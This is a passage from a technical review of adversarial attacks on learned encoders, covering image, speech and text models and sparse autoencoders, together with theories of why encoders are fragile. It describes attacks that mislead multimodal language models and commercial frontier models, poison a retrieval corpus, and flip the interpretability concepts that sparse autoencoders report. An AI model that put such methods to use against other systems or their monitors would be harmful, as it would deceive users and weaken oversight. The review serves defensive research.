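| Strongest fixed pattern (FG-UAP) | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Average of all 34 | 34.5% | 40.5% |

Çağatan and colleagues give no unit for their PGD budgets, but it is almost certainly brightness levels. On the 0–1 scale, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image, and a budget of 0.25 would be unlikely to leave 35% accuracy. If the unit is brightness levels, a change of one level per pixel, an eighth of the usual budget, reduced the accuracy of all eight encoders to between 0.1% and 1.2%. MoCoV3 has a real advantage at the quarter-level budget, but this has little practical importance because ordinary image files store whole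 levels and would round such a change away.

For each of the eight encoders, adding a single fixed pattern to every photograph reduced accuracy to 4.4% or less. The weakness therefore isn't limited to images that happen to lie close to a decision boundary.

Rankings among the encoders are less certain. When the attack used one small gradient step instead of PGD, the supervised encoder was the most robust of the eight on CIFAR-10 (42.8%) and CIFAR-100 (24.5%), but only fifth on ImageNet. Robustness also varied with training details within a single method. The first version of MoCo lost 71% of its accuracy on average, the second 52% and the third 46%, though all three are contrastive. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from the first version to the second to a small extra network between the encoder and the training objective.

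DINO did better and MoCoV3 did worse when the encoder was a transformer, a design that cuts the image into patches and compares them with each other. The accuracy of a DINO transformer about four times the size of the ResNets fell from 78.0% to 8.4% under PGD with a budget of 1, which was still the best result in the study for that attack. Differences of a few points are hard to trust here, because a smaller DINO transformer scored 0.0% after 20 steps of PGD and 3.8% after 40, although a longer attack should do at least as much damage.

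### CLIP and newer image encoders

CLIP learned from far more images than these encoders did, and its images were paired with text instead of labels. Studies of CLIP often use budgets smaller than 8 levels. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, tests its defence at 1, 2 and 4 levels with AutoAttack, which combines versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes.

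*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) attacks CLIP without using labels or captions. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each patch of the image draws on each of the others. The attack both moves the final code away from the original and shifts attention to patches that previously received little. With a budget of 8 levels, CLIP classified none of 1,000 ImageNet photographs correctly. When the attack only moved the code, CLIP classified 0.1% correctly.

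Clean accuracy is not reported for these photographs, but it must have been above 40%, because CLIP still scored higher than that under two attacks that used only its outputs. In a search for captions, a budget of 2 levels was enough to keep every correct caption out of CLIP's ten best matches for 99% of altered photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned images.

The same attack reduced DINOv2's segmentation score from 45.0% to 0.9% at 8 levels, in line with what Pulfer and colleagues found for that encoder. It had a milder effect on depth estimates, raising the typical error from 0.46 to 1.34, while an attack that targeted those estimates directly raised it to 2.74. DINOv2 and CLIP differ in training data, objectives and use of text, so their shared weakness is good evidence that the problem extends beyond any one of these.

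Attacks also work on larger systems that contain such encoders. LLaVA is a language model that takes codes from a CLIP encoder as part of its input. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), LLaVA's score on one benchmark fell from 75.5 to 28.4 with an attack budget of 4 levels, and to 26.3 with 8. With a version of CLIP hardened against attacks, the score at 8 levels was 35.7, so at least part of the weakness probably lies in the encoder. The score without an attack was lower with the hardened version, at 67.1.

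Recent commercial models are vulnerable too, even though attackers can't inspect their weights. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, altered each photograph so that its codes in several public encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, approached those of a different image. Frontier models from three companies then often described the altered photograph as if it showed the other image. However, these attacks changed pixel values by up to 16 levels, twice the usual limit, and attacks on open models with a limit of 8 levels succeeded far less often.

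### Does rounding the code help?

All the codes so far can vary continuously, so a small push always has some effect. A discrete tokeniser instead turns an image into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model receives text. Its encoder first produces a list of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. It then replaces each one with the nearest entry in a codebook $e_1, \dots, e_K$:

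$$q_i = \arg\min_k \|h_i - e_k\|_2$$

Rounding a vector to the nearest codebook entry removes most small movements but magnifies those that cross a boundary between entries. Suppose the codebook has entries at 0 and 1. A vector that moves from 0.30 to 0.45 keeps the same token, but one that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 changes token, so a shift of 0.02 becomes a shift of 1. Rounding can therefore protect an encoder only if attacks move the vectors by less than the typical distance to the nearest boundary.

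They move them much further, as Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found. Their attack ignores the codebook and pushes the vectors as far as possible before rounding:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \|h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x)\|_2^2$$

This is the latent displacement attack applied to the whole sequence. They also attacked complete classifiers. Rounding keeps the tokens constant almost everywhere, so the gradient through that step is zero. Ordinary PGD would therefore make no progress, and a tokeniser could look robust for that reason alone. They avoided this with a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the rounding step were not there.

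The table shows the accuracy of two undefended tokenisers. TiTok serves here as the image encoder of FuseLIP, a model that matches images and text. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Tokeniser | Dataset | Clean | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiTok | Imagenette | 93.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| TiTok | Caltech101 | 74.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| UniTok | Imagenette | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
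| UniTok | ImageNet | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Attacks that did not use the labels did nearly as much damage as attacks on the whole classifier, except at the smallest budgets. Rounding may absorb some very small movements, which could explain the exception, but the results do not isolate its effect. A proper test would compare the same encoder with and without the rounding step.

The tokenisers differed more in their reconstructions. At 4 and 8 levels, TiTok's reconstructions of attacked images were badly distorted, while FlexTok, a third tokeniser, still produced clearly recognisable subjects. Yet the attacks had similar effects on classifiers that used tokens from either one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues judged the reconstructions by eye from a few examples, so this is only a hint that some designs preserve more of the image.

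Tokenisers are also only partly independent evidence against blaming the VAE, because they descend from the VQ-VAE, a variant of the VAE with a codebook, and learn largely by reconstructing images. But they lack the ordinary VAE's Gaussian prior and noisy codes, so those features can't be necessary for the fragility. UniTok is the more useful case because its training also includes CLIP's objective of matching images to text, and it is evidently still fragile.

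### Speech encoders

For speech, the input is a waveform, and researchers usually limit the added noise by the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{\text{root-mean-square speech}}{\text{root-mean-square noise}}$$

A signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB allows noise with about 3% of the amplitude of the speech, and 22 dB allows about 8%. The ratio is an average over the whole recording, so listeners may still hear the noise. An attacker could put most of it into a pause between words, where no speech would mask it. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses the 30 dB limit but adds an attack that takes human hearing into account.

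The main speech encoders, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, learn from unlabelled recordings. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) applies the latent displacement attack, which requires no transcript, to wav2vec 2.0.

Early results for speech were milder than those for images. *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (2021) tested encoders on identifying what a speaker wanted from a spoken command. Attacks computed on the encoder itself reduced accuracy from 100% to 55.7% for wav2vec 2.0 and to 69.7% for HuBERT. The test presumably used only recordings the system had already understood, since accuracy started at 100%. Random noise did much less damage. Attacks computed on the other encoder were also weaker. On an emotion recognition test, for example, wav2vec 2.0 kept 87.3% accuracy under noise computed on HuBERT.

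*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a later study of speech recognition, found much greater damage. It reports attacks computed on three recognisers together and then applied to those three and to others. At 30 dB, attacks meant to spoil the transcript succeeded every time on every recogniser, including those not used to compute the noise. Making a recogniser output a sentence of the attacker's choice was harder. Measured word by word, these attacks succeeded 88.0% of the time with a large wav2vec 2.0 model but only 21.7% of the time with a version of WavLM.

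The two studies are hard to reconcile exactly, because a transcript offers many more chances for error than a choice between a few commands. The second study also doesn't test frozen encoders, because its recognisers were trained further on transcribed speech. Speech encoders are clearly vulnerable, but there is less evidence that they are as fragile as image encoders. The 2026 study has a more suitable design, with frozen encoders, linear heads and four kinds of attack, one of which moves the code as far as possible.

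### What counts as a small change to a text

Text consists of separate characters and tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't change it by 1% as they could a pixel's brightness. Researchers therefore measure the size of a change by counting edits, usually with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of CLIP's text encoder, counts character edits, while other studies count token edits.

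Small edits to text preserve meaning much less reliably than small pixel changes to images. Replacing one letter turns "the bridge is now safe" into "the bridge is not safe", and an encoder that gave both sentences the same code would be excessively invariant. A large displacement of the code after one edit is therefore evidence of fragility only if the edit preserves the meaning, which someone has to check.

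*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that score a text's quality or how well it answers a query. Its attacks include misspelled and swapped words, replacements that a language model suggests because they fit the context, and inserted content, which is no longer a small change. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) instead studies ordinary rewording. It tests how embedding models cope with the edits people make as false claims spread online, which resembles testing an image encoder with blur or compression.

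There is some evidence that small edits harm text encoders. In the study of CLIP's text encoder, versions trained to resist character edits were at least 9.9 percentage points more accurate under attack than ordinary ones, for every model and dataset tested. The ordinary encoders must therefore have lost at least that much accuracy to the attacks. This is a real weakness, though the figure alone doesn't show that their accuracy collapsed as the image encoders' did.

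Many attacks on text-embedding models don't rely on small changes. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) describes attacks that add a few specially written passages to a search engine's collection. Such a passage needs a code close to those of likely queries, but it doesn't have to resemble any existing text. The study also found that Contriever, an embedding model common in earlier tests, is unusually easy to attack, so results for it probably overstate the weakness of other models.

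### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Sparse autoencoders are a further step away from photographs. Researchers use them to interpret a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a text. If $h$ is a list of activations, the sparse autoencoder computes

$$z = \phi(W h + b)$$

The code $z$ is usually much longer than $h$ (about 131,000 numbers in one case below), but the function $\phi$ sets nearly all entries of $z$ to zero. Ideally, each nonzero entry stands for a concept that a person can name, so the code is a list of the concepts active in the text.

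Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked codes from two sizes of Gemma 2 and from Llama 3. They allowed the attacker to replace one token or add one at the end. The search used gradients to shortlist promising tokens, then tried them out. To measure the effect on the code, they took the $k$ largest entries before and after the change and computed the share that no longer matched:

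$$d(z, z') = 1 - \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

Here $I_k(z)$ is the set of positions of the $k$ largest entries. Some attacks aimed to change this set as much as possible, and others aimed to make it resemble the set for an unrelated text, a form of latent matching. For most models, each pair of texts shared less than 30% of their active concepts before the attack. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap. The attacks could also switch chosen concepts on or off.

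Li and colleagues report that the attacks usually succeeded without much effect on the language model's own activations. If so, most of the instability arises in the sparse autoencoder. A likely reason is that $\phi$ uses a hard cutoff to select which entries to keep. Suppose it keeps the two largest of three entries, 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. If the last one rises by 0.02, it replaces the second, and half the listed concepts change. A similar jump occurs when a vector crosses a boundary in a tokeniser's codebook.

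The measure exaggerates such cases because it counts which concepts are active and ignores how strongly active they are. In the example, the code moved a Euclidean distance of about 4.3, which is large relative to its length of 5.8, but the concept that matters most didn't change. A monitor that checks for one strong concept might therefore be safer than the overlap suggests, although the attacks on individual concepts give some reason to doubt this.

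The texts were also short, mostly between 5 and 30 tokens. Changing one token in ten alters a text more than a faint pattern alters a photograph, and it may change the text's meaning. Li and colleagues assume that meaning shifts roughly in proportion to the number of edits, but adding a single "not" can reverse it. The edits had only a small effect on the language model's activations, which is some evidence that the meaning usually stayed the same, since those activations should change when the meaning does.

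### Comparing the families

The table compares the main results with Cemgil and colleagues' result for an ordinary VAE. A dash means the study gives no matching clean figure.

| Encoder | Test | Budget | Attack | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | coloured digits | 25 levels | PGD on the head | 93.8% | 5.8% |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1 level (probably) | PGD on the classifier | 76.1% | 0.3% |
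| MoCoV3 ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1 level (probably) | PGD on the classifier | 74.6% | 0.8% |
| DINO, larger transformer | ImageNet | 1 level (probably) | PGD on the classifier | 78.0% | 8.4% |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 8 levels | encoder only | – | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | segmentation | 8 levels | encoder only | 45.0% | 0.9% |
| TiTok (discrete) | Imagenette | 2 levels | AutoAttack | 93.6% | 2.6% |
| CaffeNet (supervised) | distance to another image's code | 10 levels | latent matching | 100% | 12% |
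| wav2vec 2.0 recogniser | spoiling a transcript | 30 dB | noise from three recognisers | – | 100% success |
| Sparse autoencoder | concepts shared with another text | one token | latent matching | under 30% | doubled in one example |

Only the three rows for ResNet-50 and DINO are directly comparable, because they come from one study with the same images, budget and attack. The first two also share a network design, so the difference of only half a percentage point between them reflects training alone. The CLIP result is for the same image collection but a much larger budget, so it can't show whether CLIP is more or less fragile than the others. Text-embedding models have no row because there is no single measure of a small change to text by which to compare them.

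The rows for speech and sparse autoencoders are evidence that the problem occurs outside images, but not that it is equally severe there. They can't be ranked against the image rows because three per cent noise in a recording, one word in a sentence and one brightness level have no common scale.

The photograph encoders in the table fail at a small fraction of the VAE's budget, but this difference may come from the images rather than from VAEs being more robust. VAE studies often allow changes of 0.1, about three times the usual 8 levels, but they use simpler images. A digit has a few bold strokes and only ten possible labels, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of which differ in fine detail. A larger photograph also gives the attacker more pixels to change. Sabour and colleagues' difficulties with digits suggest that supervised encoders also benefit from simple images.

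Only the latent matching rows measure the codes themselves. The best evidence on displacement is still Petrov and Kwiatkowska's comparison of seven encoders, whose codes all moved a long way under 50 steps of PGD. Testing whether a VAE's codes are easier to move than these would require training a VAE on the same photographs with the same network design and attacking it with the same budget.

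## Whether the failures share a cause

An explanation that covers every family of encoders has to apply to those trained without labels, such as the VAE, SimCLR and DINO. It should also imply some change to the training or the data that would make codes more stable, so that researchers can test it.

### Training constrains the code only at certain images

Like the ELBO, ordinary supervised training scores the encoder only at the training images. It minimises

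$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p\big(y_i \mid f(x_i)\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training image $x_i$. The encoder $f$ appears only at those $n$ images, so each step of the argument about the VAE's encoder carries over. The explanation of the VAE's smooth decoder does not, because a classifier has no decoder and no noisy codes.

Contrastive training is a little different. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, write its loss for an image $x$ as

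$$-\log \frac{s(x,x^+)}{s(x,x^+) + \sum_i s(x,x_i^-)}, \qquad s(x,y) = e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau}$$

Here $x^+$ is an altered view of the same image, the $x_i^-$ are other images, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar codes from dissimilar ones. The loss still depends on the encoder only at the images used in training, but random cropping, recolouring and blurring (data augmentation) make that set enormous. Training also pushes the code of each altered image towards the code of the other view of the same image. So the claim that nothing fixes the codes around a training image is false for changes that augmentation can produce.

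SimCLR's random augmentations cover few of the ways an image can change. About nine numbers describe each augmentation: four for the position, size and shape of the crop, four for the colours and one for the blur. Around a given image, augmentation therefore covers roughly nine directions, while an attacker can use 150,528 (three colour values for each pixel of a 224 × 224 image). Supervised training usually includes augmentation too, with the same limitation.

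If this is right, changing the mix of crops and colours should have only a small effect on robustness. Çağatan and colleagues compared versions of BYOL trained with different augmentations. Attacks that compute a separate change for each image removed, on average, 56% of the accuracy of the version trained with the full set, and 60% for the versions trained without colour changes or with only crops and colour changes. Attacks that add one fixed pattern to every image removed 39% with the full set and 46% to 48% with the reduced sets. These differences are small, as predicted, but the prediction was easy to meet because it set no precise limit on the size of the effect.

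A bigger difficulty is that the missing constraint explains why an encoder may be unstable but not which changes to an image will make it fail. Attacks that Mądry and colleagues computed on a separately trained copy of a network also worked on the original, though less well. If the codes of nearby images were simply arbitrary, two networks trained from different starting weights should be vulnerable to different changes, and an attack on one should rarely work on the other. Something the two networks share must therefore make both vulnerable to some of the same changes.

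The obvious candidates for a shared cause are the encoders' design and the data. Design is a candidate because Sabour and colleagues could perturb an image to match another image's code even in an untrained network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also argues that the weakness is typical of convolutional networks as a class.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

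Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the class, although people don't notice them. A network trained for accuracy has no reason to ignore them. Let $u(x)$ be a detector for such a pattern and let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The pattern is useful if the average of $y\,u(x)$ is positive, and it is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst change within the budget:

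$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,u(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose the average of $y\,u(x)$ is 0.3 and an attacker can shift $u$ by 0.5 in either direction. The worst-case average is then −0.2, so under attack the pattern points to the wrong class on average.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that used deliberately wrong labels. The researchers altered each training image imperceptibly until a classifier gave it a different class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, every image that looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary photographs correctly, so the alterations must have contained features that generally help to identify cats.

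This account explains why attacks transfer, since different networks trained on the same photographs would learn the same patterns. It also seems to predict that encoders trained without labels will learn these patterns too, because they are in the images rather than the labels.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested that prediction in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used another of Ilyas and colleagues' procedures to build two artificial training sets. For each original image, they altered a different, randomly drawn image until a classifier gave the two nearly the same code, which amounts to latent matching without a budget. They then gave the altered image the original's label. This procedure transfers mostly invisible patterns when the classifier is ordinary, but visible content, such as edges and colours, when it is adversarially trained.

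They then trained encoders on each set by four methods: supervised learning, SimCLR, filling in masked patches (MAE) and removing noise (a diffusion model). They trained linear heads on the same sets and tested them on ordinary images. They scored each result as a share of the accuracy the same method reached when trained on ordinary images.

On CIFAR-10, visible content gave at least 79% of normal accuracy with every method, while invisible patterns gave 43% with SimCLR and 31% with the worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, invisible patterns gave 64.5% with training on labels but at most about 14% with SimCLR or diffusion. Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, not real properties of the objects.

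The experiment may disadvantage encoders trained without labels more than it appears to. An altered image probably still resembles the random image it started from, and its label is unrelated to that visible content. Supervised training can pick up the faint pattern because only the pattern predicts the label. SimCLR trains without the label, so nothing in its objective favors the pattern over the visible content, and its random blurring may well erase the pattern. The low scores show that such encoders don't pick up a supervised network's hidden patterns from these images, but leave open whether they rely on hidden patterns of their own when they learn from ordinary photographs.

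Li and colleagues also extracted patterns from the three kinds of encoder trained without labels, and these didn't carry over to other methods either. That suggests each method learns its own faint patterns. The failures could then share a cause in a loose sense, in that every method relies on whatever faint patterns serve its objective, even if those patterns differ.

Another result from Li and colleagues is stronger evidence against blaming the data alone. If invisible patterns were the whole problem, encoders trained on images that contain only visible, robust content should be stable. Ilyas and colleagues had reported good robustness for a classifier trained this way. But when Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack with a budget of 4 levels, accuracy was 3.5% for a supervised encoder and 0.2% for a contrastive one. These encoders were almost as fragile as those trained on ordinary images, as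 expected if the missing constraint on nearby images also causes fragility.

People may also be able to recognize some of the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that ordinary attacks, both targeted and untargeted, produce perturbations containing features that people can identify. This is consistent with the idea that attacks add real information about the wrong class, but it conflicts with the idea that this information is meaningless to humans.

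### High-dimensional geometry

The cause may be the number of dimensions, rather than the training or particular patterns. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that images come from a smooth generator. Much like a VAE's decoder, it turns a random point $z$, whose $d$ coordinates are independent and normally distributed, into an image. They then ask how far a typical point is from another class.

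The answer comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let $\Phi(a)$ be the share of a bell curve that lies below $a$. If a class has probability $\Phi(a)$, the points that are in the class or within distance $\eta$ of it have a total probability of at least $\Phi(a + \eta)$. A class that fills half the probability has $a = 0$, so for a distance of 2 the total is at least

$$\Phi(0 + 2) \approx 97.7\%$$

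A flat boundary keeps points furthest from the class. If the class consists of all points whose first coordinate is below 0, the points within 2 of it are those whose first coordinate is below 2, which make up 97.7% of the total. For a class of the same size with a more intricate boundary, at least as many points lie within 2. So at least 95% of the points outside the class (47.7% out of 50% of the total) lie within 2 of it.

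A distance of 2 is small when there are many dimensions. A point's typical distance from the origin is about $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, so a point can reach the other class by moving a fifth of that distance when $d$ is 100, or a fiftieth when $d$ is 10,000. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor of $L$, this move changes the image by at most $2L$.

The theorem holds for every classifier on such data, however it was trained, but it concerns decisions and does not show that an encoder must be unstable. For example, an encoder could recover $z$ from the image. Two random points in 100 dimensions are typically about $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$ apart, so a change that moves the code by 2 gives a normalised displacement of only 0.14. This encoder is quite stable, yet for any head that splits the data in half, an attacker can use changes of this size to fool the head on at least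 95% of the points. This geometry could explain wrong answers from heads, but not the large displacements that Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured.

It doesn't explain the wrong answers of real classifiers very well either. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and estimated the bound for it. They then measured how large a change was needed to fool real classifiers on a quarter of the images, relative to the typical norm of an image.

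| Classifier | Altered image must come from the generator | Any alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit for any classifier | 10% | 10% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Geometry allows a classifier that withstands changes 500 times as large as those that fool the ordinary network. The two columns also show that the ordinary network is about 30 times easier to fool with arbitrary alterations than with ones that keep the image realistic. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this gap can always be kept to a factor of 2 or less, because a classifier could replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and classify that instead, without losing accuracy on generated images. Most of the measured weakness is therefore avoidable in principle, and it concerns images unlike any in the data, where training does not constrain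 the classifier.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the geometry of the network instead of the data. For each class, they consider all the images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident, and then estimate the set's dimension from the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their main directions:

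$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The effective dimension of a set of images measures how many directions its variance is spread across. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 50 if the variance is spread evenly over 50. For real CIFAR-10 images of a class, it was estimated at about 10. For the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to the class, it was estimated at about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. A set that fills nearly every dimension passes close to almost any image, so a small change to an image should be enough to move it into the set.

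CLIP gave a similar result, although it is trained on captions instead of class labels. Salvatore and colleagues looked for images whose code had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the code of a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a vague phrase. The matching images looked like noise and filled more than 135,000 of the 150,528 dimensions of pixel space. Replacing the phrase with random letters gave about the same number of dimensions. This is evidence about the encoder itself, because meaningless images can have codes closer to a phrase than real photographs do.

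Across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, those with higher adversarial accuracy tended to have a lower-dimensional set of confidently classified inputs. For the most robust classifiers, the dimension was about 250, still far above that of real images. Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to high dimension, but their sampling method makes this hard to establish. Each sample starts as different random noise and is changed until the network is confident. If the network is fragile, a small change is enough, so the samples stay almost as varied as the noise and the measured dimension is high. The correlation would therefore appear even if high dimension were a result of fragility rather than its cause.

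### More concepts than dimensions

An encoder may also be fragile because it packs too much into its code. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than its code has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. If concept $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the code is $\sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off concept $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot z = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

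The sum on the right is interference from other concepts, and it is usually small because most concepts are absent from any given image. An attacker can make it large by adding a little of many concepts at once. If 200 concepts each overlap with concept $j$ by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for $j$ by 1, as if concept $j$ were fully present.

Superposition doesn't depend on labels or on the ELBO, so it could be a cause common to all encoders. If it is, encoders that pack in more concepts should be more fragile, and adversarial training, which makes networks more stable, should reduce the packing.

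Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested both predictions on a toy autoencoder that learns without labels to compress 100 inputs into a code of 20 numbers. When each input is rarely present, the model packs more of them into its code. As the packing increased, attacks did more damage to the reconstructions, apart from a dip where the model arranged its inputs in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing and roughly halved the average interference. This is the most relevant test for encoders in general, because the model is a plain autoencoder with no prior and no noise in its code. But its encoder is a single matrix, and they measured errors in the output, not movement of the code.

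Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network is indirect. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifiers more accurately than those of ordinary ones, and inferred that the robust networks represent fewer concepts. But a network that discards fine detail might also have activations that are easier to reconstruct.

They suggest that superposition could also explain the result of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with wrong labels. An alteration raises the reading for "cat" by adding small amounts of other useful concepts whose representations overlap with that of "cat", so a network trained on images altered this way would still learn something useful.

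Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the packing more directly by making a small classifier represent its classes in a narrow layer. In 1,000 attempts, they found no adversarial example when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. When it had a third as many, attacks succeeded, and the directions PGD found agreed closely with those the theory predicted (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97).

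Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer into transformers trained on photographs. When an attack moved an image from one of CIFAR-10's ten classes to another, they compared its effect on the other eight classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. They calculated these correlations from successful attacks, so attacks still worked with ten dimensions. Interference between classes evidently explains little about those attacks, although finer concepts inside the network might interfere. They conclude only that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not that it is necessary.

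The prediction about adversarial training has failed in some cases. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of concepts in a layer from $p_i$, each concept's share of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$$

Four equally active concepts give $F = 4$, while four with activity shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Adversarial training lowered $F$ by up to 60% in networks that had to distinguish ten classes, but roughly doubled it in some that had to distinguish only two. Wider networks were also more likely to gain concepts. A network can therefore become more robust while representing more concepts.

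This doesn't contradict Gorton and Lewis's result for ResNet-18, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction on a hard task. But it rules out the simple version of the theory, in which more packing always means more fragility. In a more careful version, the arrangement of the concepts matters more than their number. Gorton and Lewis found some support for this, since their robust models were often more robust than their level of packing implied. This version is harder to refute, because nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real encoder. All three studies used image classifiers trained with labels, so the theory's prediction for encoders like SimCLR and DINO remains untested on photographs.

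### Causes specific to one objective

It is also possible that each training method produces its own weakness. Gupta and colleagues make this case for contrastive learning, in three steps:

1. Contrastive training pushes every image's code away from every other image's, even when both show the same kind of object, so the codes spread evenly over a sphere.
2. Even spreading leaves the classes poorly separated.
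3. Poor separation puts many codes near a decision boundary, where a small change is enough to alter the answer.

Gupta and colleagues compared ordinary contrastive learning with a supervised version that pushes apart only images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between codes of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class with labels, but only 1.19 times without. Under AutoAttack, limited to changes of one brightness level, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 24.3% with labels and from 92.7% to 13.7% without. They also tried to detect pairs that probably show the same class and stop pushing them apart, which closed up to 68% of the robustness gap.

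The third step is the weakest because it assumes that an attack moves the code by the same amount in both encoders. The codes lie on a sphere of fixed size, and the pixel distance between any two photographs is the same for both encoders. An encoder that puts the classes further apart may therefore have to respond more steeply to input changes somewhere between them, which would help the attacker. On CIFAR-100, the supervised contrastive encoder lost 84% of its accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the 82% lost by a classifier trained in the ordinary way, so keeping images of the same class together doesn't reliably improve robustness.

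Gupta and colleagues also attacked published ImageNet encoders with PGD.

| Encoder | Network | Clean | Budget 0.25 levels | Budget 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 28.2% | 0.7% |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 69.0% | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 32.6% | 1.9% |
| Supervised | transformer | 81.1% | 59.6% | 27.5% |
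| MoCoV3 | transformer | 76.7% | 39.9% | 2.4% |
| DINO | transformer | 78.0% | 58.0% | 14.1% |

The figures for a quarter of a level mostly fit the theory. SimCLR is contrastive and SwAV spreads its codes evenly by other means, whereas BYOL does not push images apart.

Çağatan and colleagues' results conflict with this argument, since the contrastive MoCoV3 was their most robust ResNet-50 overall. DINO, which doesn't push images apart, lost the most accuracy to attacks that compute a separate change for each image (64%, against 61% for SimCLR and 54% for MoCoV3). They also measured the distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful relationship with robustness, which is direct evidence against the second and third steps.

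The two groups disagree less than it sounds, because both found SimCLR fragile. When Çağatan and colleagues attacked encoders with a single gradient step on ImageNet, SimCLR lost 65% of its accuracy and the supervised encoder lost 49%, as Gupta and colleagues would expect. But the finding doesn't generalise from SimCLR to contrastive learning as a whole, because MoCoV3 uses the same kind of loss and does well in one network design and badly in the other.

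With a budget of one level, all four ResNet-50 encoders are nearly useless, whether or not their training spreads codes evenly (last column of the table). This result matters more for the general claim than the ranking does. The training objective affects how quickly an encoder fails, and the effect is large for transformers. But removing the feature that Gupta and colleagues blame doesn't produce a stable encoder.

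### What transfer between encoders would show

If one altered image disrupts several separately trained encoders, they must share something that makes them vulnerable to the same changes. Results from this test are easy to misread as evidence for or against a common cause.

We should expect some transfer between any two accurate classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if two classifiers disagree on at most 2% of their data and no class is too common, then for about 95% of images, some change of length at most $3L$ alters both answers. This holds however the classifiers were built, so the existence of a shared attack is not evidence of a shared cause. Transfer is informative only when the change is much smaller than $3L$ and the attacker computed it using only one encoder.

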